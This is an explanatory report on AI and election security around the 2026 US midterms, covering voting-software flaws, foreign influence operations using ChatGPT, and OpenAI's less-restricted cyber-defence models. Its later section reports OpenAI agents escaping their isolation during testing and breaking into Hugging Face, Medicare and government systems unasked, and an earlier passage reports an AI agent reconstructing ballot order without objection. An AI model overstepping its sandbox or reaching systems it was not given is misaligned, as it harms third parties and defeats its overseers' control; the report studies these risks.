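In its June 2026 resolution, *Guidance and Authorization for Emergency Paper Ballot Procedures*, the Georgia State Election Board complained that the software had never received a comprehensive statewide security update. In August the board considered a rule to require one before the midterms. Charlene McGowan, the secretary of state's general counsel, answered that it was too late because counties were already building their ballots. She added that audits had repeatedly confirmed the system's accuracy.

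The researchers' 12 person-weeks of work was a small part of this delay. If an AI tool had found the same flaws in an afternoon, Georgia would still have needed a certified update, technicians and $15 million. Georgia is an extreme case, though. New Mexico approved the same software within months.

### How AI shortened the attacker's work

Version 5.17 also fixes a privacy flaw in Dominion's ballot scanners, which Halderman and his students disclosed in October 2022. The scanners give each ballot record a number that is supposed to be random, to hide the order in which people voted. But anyone who knows the formula that generates the numbers can recover the order.

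Max Springer, a Princeton mathematician with no background in security research, gave the 2022 paper to a $20 AI coding agent, whose maker he did not name. Springer (2026) says in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* that the agent raised no objection and within a few hours had reconstructed the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May 2026 primary.

Recovering the order does not by itself reveal who cast each ballot. With two sets of public files, Springer could identify the ballots of about 1 per cent of early in-person voters, such as the only Democrat to vote in a precinct that day. Springer says that with scanner logs and check-in times, the agent matched most of Heard County's 650 early voters to a ballot and came within one swap for the rest, and that it got the same result for 1,860 voters in Cherokee County.

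In a comment on the post, one reader objected that people don't always scan their ballots in the order they check in, and that Springer had no way to verify the matches. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office also said the method still involved guesswork. But the main finding, that the order of the ballots could be recovered, does not depend on the matches.

The Brennan Center wrote in 2026 that AI vulnerability scanning differed "only in degree" from threats election officials had prepared for, but Springer's experiment suggests that the difference matters. Georgia had not patched this flaw partly because officials thought it was too convoluted to exploit, and that is no longer a safe reason to postpone a patch.

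The state did act quickly in July, when it told counties to remove from public records some of the data Springer had used. This needed no laboratory or federal approval, but publishing less data may make it harder for outsiders to check results.

### Websites and office networks

States and counties can repair their registration sites, results pages and office computers without federal voting-system certification. If a state runs its own registration site, its programmers may be able to patch a flaw the day they find it. But the EAC evaluates electronic poll books in a separate programme, described in its *Election Supporting Technology Evaluation Program Manual* (2024), and some states have their own approval rules for them.

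An AI tool could therefore have helped most with these systems before November, but the May plan promised only briefings to the state officials responsible for many of them. OpenAI announced free access for state election authorities on 20 October, two weeks before the election.

Local offices might have struggled even with earlier access. Testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes local governments with little or no dedicated cybersecurity staff. Installing other companies' updates promptly was probably more useful to them than scanning code. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* recommended this before the midterms, because companies with access to Mythos Preview were already patching their own products. An office that installed those patches would benefit without having any AI tools itself. Georgia's ImageCast X devices would not benefit, because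 they ran a version of Android that had received no security updates since 2015.

### Giving source code to an outside company

The three largest voting-machine makers let laboratories examine their source code but do not publish it for fear of exposing vulnerabilities, according to Votebeat's *Can VotingWorks’ publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* (2025). None appears to have commented publicly on OpenAI's terms, but the same worry would apply to Codex Security. Because the tool worked mainly through GitHub in May, a maker would have had to trust both GitHub and OpenAI with its code, and OpenAI would also have held a list of its unpatched flaws.

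A leak could do political as well as technical damage. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI (2026) summarized an August Politico report in which researchers warned that people could use real flaws to support unfounded claims of rigged elections. The company formerly called Dominion has already faced such claims.

But secrecy protects the makers less than it used to. Georgia's software has been circulating since 2021, and models such as GPT-5.4-Cyber can help analyse a program without its source code. If attackers can already study the software, a maker that refuses to let a capable tool scan it may mostly be keeping its own engineers from learning about its flaws.

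VotingWorks, a nonprofit that makes voting machines, has less to lose because it already publishes its code on GitHub. Its founder, Ben Adida, argues that openness is safer because outsiders can point out flaws. Anyone with a suitable AI model, including attackers, can now look for those flaws, so VotingWorks has a strong reason to scan its code first. Customers can't use a fix until the EAC approves it.

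### What paper ballots and audits can catch

When voters mark ballots by hand, officials can check a tabulator's count with a risk-limiting audit. They examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or move to a full count.

Ballots from the ImageCast X are harder to protect because a computer marks them. In Georgia, the device prints the voter's choices as text and as a QR code, which people cannot read. Scanners count only the code. If malware changed only the code, an audit that compared the text with the reported result could detect the change.

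If malware changed both, the paper itself would be wrong, and only voters could notice, but few do. When Halderman's team ran a mock election on devices that secretly changed one vote on every ballot, about 6 per cent of voters reported an error. If a candidate led by 500 votes out of 100,000, malware could reverse the result by switching 251 votes, and at that rate only about 15 voters would complain. Officials couldn't easily tell whether those voters had made a mistake, and they couldn't recover the intended votes.

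Georgia strengthened its checks in 2026 without changing the software. A law passed in June required officials to audit more contests in November and recount some close statewide races by hand (Billard and Emerson, 2026). The state also uses software to read the text on scanned images of ballots. Government Technology reported that the software's results almost exactly matched the original counts in the 2024 presidential race and the November 2025 elections. *Ballot Image Audit Report* (Wilson, Musick and colleagues, 2026) covers another 3.2 million images from the May primary and June runoff.

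These checks are good evidence against a fault or attack that affects only the QR codes. They cannot rule out malware that also changes the text, and an audit of images is reliable only if the scanners recorded the paper accurately. Most other states that use the ImageCast X face less risk because only the small share of voters who need an accessible device vote on it. Louisiana was an exception in 2023, when it used the machine for early voting with no paper record.

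### Evidence that manufacturers used AI tools

No registered manufacturer appears to have said publicly that it used Codex Security or TAC before the election, and neither NASS nor NASED appears to have identified one that did. In October, OpenAI was still describing an offer and named no company that had accepted it. Liberty Vote's home page promotes Frontier 1.0, a new voting system the company submitted for federal certification in November 2025, but does not mention AI security tools.

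This silence is only weak evidence that nobody used them. A manufacturer that announced an AI scan would face questions about what the scan had found, possibly months before it could install a patch. The EAC's public notices give only a short description of each approved change, so a fix that began with an AI scan could look like any other software update.

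## What OpenAI reported about foreign operations between June and November 2026

Between the May plan and the midterms, OpenAI published three threat reports covering five covert foreign influence operations. As far as OpenAI reported, none targeted the midterms or involved hacking an election system. The reports were probably more useful to journalists and social media companies than to the people who secure a county's computers, though one trick from Peru could work just as well against an American election office.

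| Operation | Published | Main audience | Breakout Scale rating (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon (China) | 10 June | Americans, and Chinese people living abroad | No separate rating |
| Tech and Tariffs (China) | 10 June | International, mostly in English | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | 25 August | Europe and the United States | 3, at the lower end |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | 8 October | Latin America | 5 |
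| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | 8 October | Readers of small and medium news sites | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

### Chinese campaigns on data centres and tariffs

The people behind Data Center Bandwagon wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for short comments and pictures in English, which they posted on X while posing as Americans. They argued that data centres and AI were raising household electricity bills. For example, they asked for comic strips about the prices in a power grid operator's capacity auction, where power plants sell a promise to be available when demand peaks. They based this request on a real regional newspaper's reporting and posted the results next to links to real news stories. OpenAI said in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology firm with provincial governments as clients.

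The same group harassed Chinese dissidents abroad. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on one of them, Li Ying, known online as Teacher Li. The group also asked for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically, and for help editing its work reports. One report set out a plan for Facebook that included believable personas, paid advertisements, and backup accounts in case Facebook closed the first ones.

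Tech and Tariffs used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators specified that the cartoons should show Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. Their vocabulary suggested a connection to China's police, and one operator called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. The operators also asked ChatGPT to outline a system for watching what "key persons" posted online. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

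OpenAI linked these accounts to others on X that had claimed since late 2025 that their ChatGPT data had been compromised. It made the link because accounts from one set amplified the other's posts and, on one occasion, accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. ChatGPT had not written the posts making the claims, which OpenAI called "entirely false". OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in category 1 and found that most posts from the two campaigns had drawn little or no response.

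OpenAI had a stake in this investigation because one campaign had attacked the company by name and the other had attacked the data centres it depends on. PC Gamer reported in the headline of *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the operation had "achieved basically nothing", which fits OpenAI's findings. OpenAI argued that the campaigns still mattered because they showed which messages Chinese operators were testing. It compared them to earlier Chinese campaigns against rare-earth mining companies.

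That comparison is reasonable, but a careless reader could conclude from it that opposition to data centres is largely foreign. OpenAI acknowledged that concerns about energy prices already existed and that the debate was legitimate. Hardly anyone responded to the posts, so the campaign can explain very little of the opposition.

### The International Burke Institute

The August case was more elaborate. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), users in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. They asked ChatGPT for posts, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. The posts appeared on X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Substack and Telegram and linked to the institute's articles. Some were published under the institute's name, and others came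 from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary readers but posted little else.

ChatGPT did not write the articles themselves. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 articles that the website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute but carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Other articles seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. The site also ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia.

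Journalists could check much of this for themselves. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the site, who had not known it was using her name. The list also included scholars who had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the accusation in a statement responding to a report in Le Monde. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but could not tell how they were connected to the users in Russia.

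One of the Russian users also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of their posts. American Observer, one of the channels aimed at the United States, promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while posts about the institute got few views. OpenAI reported no material about the midterms on the channels aimed at the United States.

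### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published 26 days before the midterms, described an operation run from Russia that OpenAI gave its highest rating so far. The operators wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. They used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). They also used it to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

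Most of the work happened outside ChatGPT. The operators ran a front organization, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They controlled it through a fake persona named Mia Clark. The center recruited local researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote most of its material, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

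The operation's most successful trick was a fake email. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had posed as the regional education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event. NPR found that after a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. Because the event was real, news outlets could report it accurately and still help the operation.

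The operators also spread simpler fakes. In Ecuador, they circulated audio clips in which the Ukrainian consul seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who said that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

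Johnson reported that OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 out of 6. It was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Category 5 means that prominent people have amplified an operation, which fits the Polish politician's reaction. The rating covers the whole operation, so it is poor evidence that AI made it successful. Someone without a language model could have written the email to the schools. OpenAI also warned that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so the firmest evidence of their influence comes from the news reports and official denials.

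OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a Russian agency, but the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organization. Politology is reportedly a successor to the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late oligarch whose Internet Research Agency interfered in the 2016 US election. Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over that network (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). The questions suggest a connection to Politology but don't prove one, because people also ask about organizations they don't work for.

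### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operation relied more on ChatGPT for writing. Its operators used the model to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk reported that the earliest appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. American politics was a lesser theme.

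OpenAI did not name the outlets, but journalists identified some of them. One persona posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site, in a community section where anyone can sign up and publish. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cited. Middle East Monitor has since taken down the author pages.

One of the outlets had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, though that is weak evidence of how many people read the articles. Johnson noted that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI put the articles in category 4 because real news outlets had published them, and the operation's social media comments in category 2. The same operators had much more success with editors than with fake commenters. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI sees this pattern across the 30 influence operations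 it has exposed since 2024.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI did more than save the Iranians time. It helped them write well enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which he thinks would have been much harder for a similar operation a few years ago. This is some of the best evidence in the three reports that a model made an influence operation more effective. A good human editor could have done the same job, but would have cost more and might have questioned the work.

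### No new cases of state-backed hacking

Between June and the election, OpenAI does not appear to have published any case of state-backed hackers using its models. From 4 August to 30 September, its *Security* news page listed nine posts, and none had a title about such hackers. One covered a model distillation campaign, meaning an effort to train another model on the answers of OpenAI's models. OpenAI did keep publishing on crime. In August it banned accounts that a scam network in Poipet, Cambodia, used for romance fraud and fake investments, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

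State-backed hackers still appeared to be interested in AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes how criminals, political activists and suspected state-sponsored groups used Claude for hacking between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic thinks people worry too much about AI's ability to write exploits, compared with the help it gives at every stage of an attack. That help lets hackers reach more targets faster and with fewer resources. None of the hacking cases involved Anthropic's strongest models.

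Some of these groups, or others like them, probably tried ChatGPT too. OpenAI may have missed them, or found them and kept the cases private. Its most recent published hacking cases seem to be from October 2025, before it released any cyber-permissive model. The public therefore had no new evidence from OpenAI on whether its models still gave hackers little beyond what they could find elsewhere.

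The reported material closest to an operation against the midterms was about American politics in general, such as the comments about electricity bills and the posts on American Observer. In late October OpenAI also set up an election "war room". According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, it was meant to stop OpenAI's models from acting in a rogue way and users from breaking the company's rules. On election day, WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) described it as a centre for monitoring misinformation and supporting voters. Neither description includes watching for attacks on election offices.

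### What a county could do with the reports

A security officer in a county election office works best with specific technical clues, called indicators, such as the web address of a phishing site or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. The officer can block the address, then search the office's records to see whether anyone has visited it. If someone has, the officer knows which computer to check first.

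The June and August reports contained almost nothing of this kind, because the operations they described did not involve breaking into computers. The reports named websites, Telegram channels and hashtags. Blocking American Observer on the county's computers would not have protected voters, who would read it on their own phones. The reports were no more useful to a manufacturer with access to Codex Security, because they described no product flaws.

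The methods in the October report were more relevant. Someone could pose as a state election office, as the Russians posed as Lima's education authority, and tell county clerks to move a polling place. Staff can easily guard against this by calling a number they already know to confirm any unusual instruction. County officials who read the report on 8 October could have introduced that rule before the midterms at almost no cost.

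The Bolivian recording suggests a similar risk on election day, when someone could circulate a fake clip of a poll worker saying that the machines had failed and voters should go home. An election office could decide in advance who would check such a claim, where it would post a denial, and which local reporters it would call. But election officials had already dealt with fake videos of ballots in 2024, so the report probably gave many of them another example of a familiar risk.

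### Who else received the findings

Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI shared information on both October cases with "relevant authorities". The phrase could refer to American agencies, Latin American governments or both. The June and August reports do not mention any private sharing, but OpenAI may still have shared their findings.

In February 2025, OpenAI said its findings were particularly valuable to hosting companies, software developers, social media companies and independent researchers. A hosting company can use them to take down a website, and a social media company can use them to close fake accounts. OpenAI did not list election offices. Even if the findings led to better protection through their security software, these offices would not necessarily learn that someone had targeted them.

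There is no public evidence that OpenAI sent technical indicators or warnings to any election office between June and November 2026. It may have had nothing relevant to send, or it may have warned a federal agency and left the agency to tell the states, a less dependable route after the cuts to CISA and the EI-ISAC. Anthropic was similarly vague, saying it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate".

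### Does exposure work?

The case for publishing is strongest when an operation depends on a false identity. Even if the users who promoted the Burke Institute open new ChatGPT accounts, they cannot easily restore the institute's reputation now that OpenAI and Fortune have shown what is on its website. The researchers at the Social Research Center can find out who was behind their employer. Editors who receive an article from an unknown expert on Iran have a reason to check that the expert exists.

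There is less evidence that exposure deters anyone. In February 2026 OpenAI described how a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had targeted Li Ying, and in June it reported that another group had tried to do the same. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to write detailed accounts of their own work, although OpenAI had been publishing such cases for two years. Linvill told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught. More careful operators may respond to the reports by running models on their own computers instead. OpenAI said in June that it did not know why the Chinese groups had chosen an American model.

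The main objection is still that OpenAI reports on itself and chooses its cases. Outsiders can check the copied articles and the event at the Peruvian school, so the reports are good evidence that these operations existed. But the reports cannot show how common such operations were, and the lack of any mention of hacking should not reassure election defenders much. Anthropic also selects its cases, but it published hacking cases from the same period, which readers could compare with OpenAI's account.

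The reports also came late. The false claims about ChatGPT data began more than six months before OpenAI wrote about them, and the first Iranian article appeared 15 months before the October report. Some delay is unavoidable, since investigators have to trace the accounts and might alert the operators if they published too soon. A private warning can go out earlier and on weaker evidence, so it is more useful to an election office than a public report. Bolivia's government had to answer the rumour about La Paz's water during the protests, five months before OpenAI published its account.

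## Wider access and the midterm elections, August to November 2026

OpenAI expanded its security programmes in August, September and October 2026, but only the October announcement mentioned elections. On 20 October, 14 days before the midterms, OpenAI said it had offered voting-machine makers and state election authorities free access to its security models. By then, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which gave election defenders a new reason to be careful with the tools.

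### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

On 10 August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access that roughly match the upper two TAC levels from May. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives them models specially trained for riskier work, such as writing exploits or attacking a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI recommended that most defenders start with Blue.

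Blue removes the separate filters that screen users' requests but leaves the model's own refusals in place. Red customers can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of the general model GPT-5.6 Sol. It refuses much less, and OpenAI also trained it to find unknown vulnerabilities and combine several exploits into one attack. Many defenders had been complaining about refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

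One of OpenAI's examples shows what Red access permits. The request was for a Mac program that bypasses the system's password protection and decrypts Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without Blue access, as did GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. A tester hired by a company to imitate a thief might need such a program, but the ScopeCreep malware of 2025 also stole login cookies. In May OpenAI had said it would keep blocking password theft even for approved users, so it seems to have relaxed that rule for Red customers.

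This makes the choice of customers more important than in May. OpenAI said it relied on identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations by customers. From 1 September it also required everyone with an individual Daybreak account to use a hardware security key.

### What the 95 per cent figure measures

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent of the requests in a test of advanced security work, compared with 57.3 per cent for GPT-5.5-Cyber. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0 per cent with Blue access and 1.5 per cent without it.

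"Completes" is misleading because the test measures how often a model responds to requests for tasks such as getting past a login or turning limited access to a computer into full control. A model could apparently score highly by writing exploits that don't work.

Blue may still be useful despite the 2.0 per cent result, because OpenAI built the test from the kinds of request that GPT-5.6 Sol was trained to refuse, and Blue doesn't change that training. Blue would probably answer if a manufacturer asked it to check the code that loads election files onto a tabulator. OpenAI didn't publish the success rate for ordinary defensive requests like that one, which would have been more informative for election defenders.

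OpenAI also didn't say how many requests the test contained, or whether they included any sign that the user had permission to attack the system. If they didn't include one, the 95 per cent score partly measures how much the model would help an intruder with a stolen account.

Four other tests come closer to measuring skill, and their results were mixed.

| What the model had to do | Which did better |
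|---|---|
| Turn a known flaw into a working attack | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Find new flaws in open-source software and judge their severity | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Find flaws and write a good report on them | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attack Chrome's JavaScript engine with more of its protections switched on | GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access |

OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber lost the report-writing test because its reports were sometimes short and lacked detail. In the last test, the gap narrowed when OpenAI gave both models twice as many steps.

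A voting-machine maker has to reproduce each flaw, fix it and explain the change to a laboratory, so a clear report may be more useful to it than a clever exploit. Based on these results, Blue would probably have been enough for most of that work, without the risks of a model that complies with almost any request.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. The best outside evidence of the model's ability is a pair of flaws it found in Chrome's JavaScript engine. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix under the catalogue number CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also said the model had found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, but did not name the system while repairs were under way.

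### A billion dollars for essential services

On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders with small budgets, but did not mention elections. OpenAI wanted defenders to use the full amount within six months. The programme is worldwide but starts in the United States, where the priorities include water systems, electricity grids, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers.

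As The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* pointed out, the $1 billion is not cash. Its value therefore depends partly on the prices OpenAI sets for its own products. The federal government cut about $10 million a year from the MS-ISAC and EI-ISAC, a hundredth of OpenAI's figure. But that money had helped pay for services, such as blocking malicious web addresses, that a small office could use without running an AI model.

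Some election defenders could still have qualified. A county election office is normally part of a local government, and OpenAI invites state and local governments to "register their interest" in support on its *Daybreak* page. VotingWorks might have qualified both as a nonprofit and as a maintainer of public code. It was less clear whether the commercial manufacturers qualified, because they supply critical infrastructure but don't operate it. Registering interest does not guarantee help, and a subsidy may cover only part of the price.

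The announcement included a pilot with the MS-ISAC, the threat-sharing body for state and local governments. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) described the pilot as training government defenders to use OpenAI's models. OpenAI said a first group from the public sector and water systems would get Daybreak access, guided training and hands-on help checking and fixing flaws. It did not say how many organizations would take part.

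Neither OpenAI nor the Center for Internet Security, which runs the MS-ISAC, appears to have named election offices among the pilot's participants. OpenAI described the MS-ISAC's members as including utilities, public hospitals, schools and law-enforcement agencies. Some election offices belong to the MS-ISAC through their state or county, so one or more may have joined the pilot, but the announcement did not reserve a place for them.

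The emphasis on training was sensible. In a 2024 survey cited in StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026), 80 per cent of respondents from local governments had fewer than five employees who worked only on security. Tyler Scarlotta of the Center for Internet Security told StateScoop that a city or county office may have only one IT or security employee, who is busy with daily tasks. Free access to a model that produces a long list of possible flaws could make that person's job harder unless someone helps sort the list.

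OpenAI had already given similar help to the water sector. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. It said teams had used the support to review code, confirm flaws and develop patches while water service continued. That week it also held its second meeting with utility companies, with participants representing 40 states and the District of Columbia. OpenAI published no comparable figures for its work with election defenders.

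Water companies had a more urgent case, since hackers had just attacked them. But in the same week, some Democrats in Congress told the Department of Homeland Security of their "grave concern that time is running out" to help election officials (McLaughlin, 2026, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*).

Voting-machine makers were also missing from the signatories of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from late August. The signatories include banks, software companies, rival AI developers and the Center for Internet Security. One signatory, Unisys, is an IT company, not the voting-machine maker Unisyn. The absence of voting-machine makers fits the small part elections played in OpenAI's wider campaign, though it is little evidence of how secure those companies are.

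OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day it announced the $1 billion. It rated the model "Critical" for its hacking ability, the level above "High", and had delayed it in early August for that reason. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that on 5 November OpenAI was still widening its early tests of Astra for defensive work, so election defenders with Blue access probably had to use the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

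### The October update

On 20 October OpenAI added two sentences about election defenders to the top of the May plan. It said it had offered registered manufacturers and state election authorities "special access to models for cyber defense at no cost" through Daybreak, and that it was also working with election service vendors.

| | May plan | October update |
|---|---|---|
| Registered manufacturers | Codex Security and TAC | "Special access" to models |
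| State election authorities | Briefings | The same access as manufacturers |
| Election service vendors | Not mentioned | OpenAI is "working with" them |
| County and city election offices | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Price | Not stated | Free for manufacturers and state authorities |
| Number of organizations using the tools | Not stated | Not stated |

The change for state authorities was the most useful, because a state with its own programmers could now scan and repair its registration site's code without waiting for federal certification.

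OpenAI said it was "working with" service vendors, which may have closed the largest gap in its May plan. These vendors can include firms that program ballots and maintain machines, and perhaps those that supply poll books or registration software. But "working with" could mean anything from full access to an initial conversation, and OpenAI did not say that vendors would get the models for free.

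OpenAI didn't say whether the access was Blue or Red. Blue is more likely for most recipients, since OpenAI recommends it as the starting point and the stated purpose was to "identify weaknesses". "Special access" could also mean Red for a manufacturer that wanted to attack its own equipment. OpenAI didn't name Codex Security in the update, so it's unclear whether the free offer covered the scanning tool or only the models behind it. OpenAI also gave no end date or usage limit, and didn't say whether the cost would come out of the $1 billion.

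It is also unclear when the offer began. OpenAI wrote that it had "offered" access, which could have happened weeks before it updated the page, so some states may have started earlier than the announcement suggests. A state that first heard about the offer on 20 October had two weeks to pass OpenAI's checks and get security keys and its own lawyers' approval, while early voting was under way in many places.

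Some state bans on private election funding also cover free security services, so the lawyers might have had a legitimate concern. An election office could have found it harder to accept a discount or a free service from OpenAI than to buy a tool at the normal price. OpenAI did not explain how it would handle these laws.

With so little time, a state would probably have gained most from less ambitious uses of Blue, such as helping a small team read suspicious log entries or work out what a malicious file does. A full scan of an old registration system in late October might have found problems that nobody could safely fix before the vote, though officials could still have watched those weak points more closely.

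### Break-ins by OpenAI's own agents

The main objection to the offer is based on OpenAI's own record in 2026. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with safeguards reduced, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wrote in its October blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face.

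Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had also accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that in June an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

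These cases show a weakness in trusted access. Identity checks can keep out people who plan to misuse a model, but they don't stop a model from going beyond what an honest user wanted. An engineer at a voting-machine company could pass every check, follow the rules, and still start an agent that enters the wrong system. Daybreak offers models with reduced safeguards, and in August OpenAI acknowledged that such models carry extra risk from "misuse or misalignment".

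OpenAI first replied that GPT-5.6-Cyber had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. It also advised customers to contain their agents by running security work in an isolated environment, away from the open internet and sensitive live systems, and testing whether the isolation holds. It told them to specify which systems an agent may touch and to monitor what it does. OpenAI also recommended a mode called auto-review, which checks an agent's riskier actions before they are carried out and can block them.

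This is good advice, but it leaves much of the work to customers. OpenAI required security keys for individual accounts but only "strongly" encouraged customers to switch from full-access mode to auto-review. Unlike a large security firm, a small manufacturer may not know how to build an isolated environment, and OpenAI's own isolation had failed.

OpenAI gave a broader answer on 21 October, the day after it updated the May plan. In the blueprint, OpenAI argued that defenders have a limited time, a "defender's window", to use advanced AI before similar hacking abilities become widely available. It said the incidents showed the need for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. It wanted companies like itself to learn from them by improving how they train and monitor models and respond when something goes wrong.

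It also asked governments to require AI developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. Under such a rule, an election vendor that ran an agent could be responsible for containing it. That may be fair, since the vendor decides what the agent can reach. But the vendor can't inspect the model or its training, so it would need OpenAI to disclose past failures and how likely they are to recur.

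On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect employees who raise concerns.

For an election vendor, the risk depends mostly on what the agent can reach. The safest use is to have it read a copy of the source code on a computer that holds nothing else of value. Letting it attack a real tabulator is riskier, and the vendor should use only a machine that will never return to service, because it would be hard to prove afterwards that the machine still ran the certified software. An agent should not have had access to a live registration database in October, when a mistake could have locked voters out or changed their records.

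The break-ins also revive an older worry about giving OpenAI a list of unpatched flaws. The agents had compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, though OpenAI's description mentions research systems and not customers' data. On 2 November OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. This is a sensible step, but the work was still being planned the day before the election.

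Manufacturers still had reason to accept the offer. A company that scanned an isolated copy of its code would have taken a small, manageable risk to find flaws that others might find first. The argument for letting agents act on systems in use during an election is much weaker.

### The last two weeks of the campaign

On the same day as OpenAI's update, senior Democrats responsible for intelligence and elections warned technology companies about "backsliding" on election security. They wanted social media companies and AI developers to do more against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*. Senator Warner had made similar demands in his March letter. Free vulnerability scanning would not have met these demands, because they concerned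 what voters see.

In its October update, OpenAI also said that ChatGPT now gave voters information on registration, deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with election officials. If someone asked for a picture of election interference, ChatGPT would produce a cartoon instead of a realistic image. This would make it harder to pass off an invented scene, such as a burning ballot box, as evidence.

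Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees also feared that President Trump might falsely allege foreign interference to discredit results he disliked, according to News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026). They wanted to be able to reach intelligence officials immediately if he did. A vendor with a list of newly discovered flaws would have had to consider how that list might look in such a dispute.

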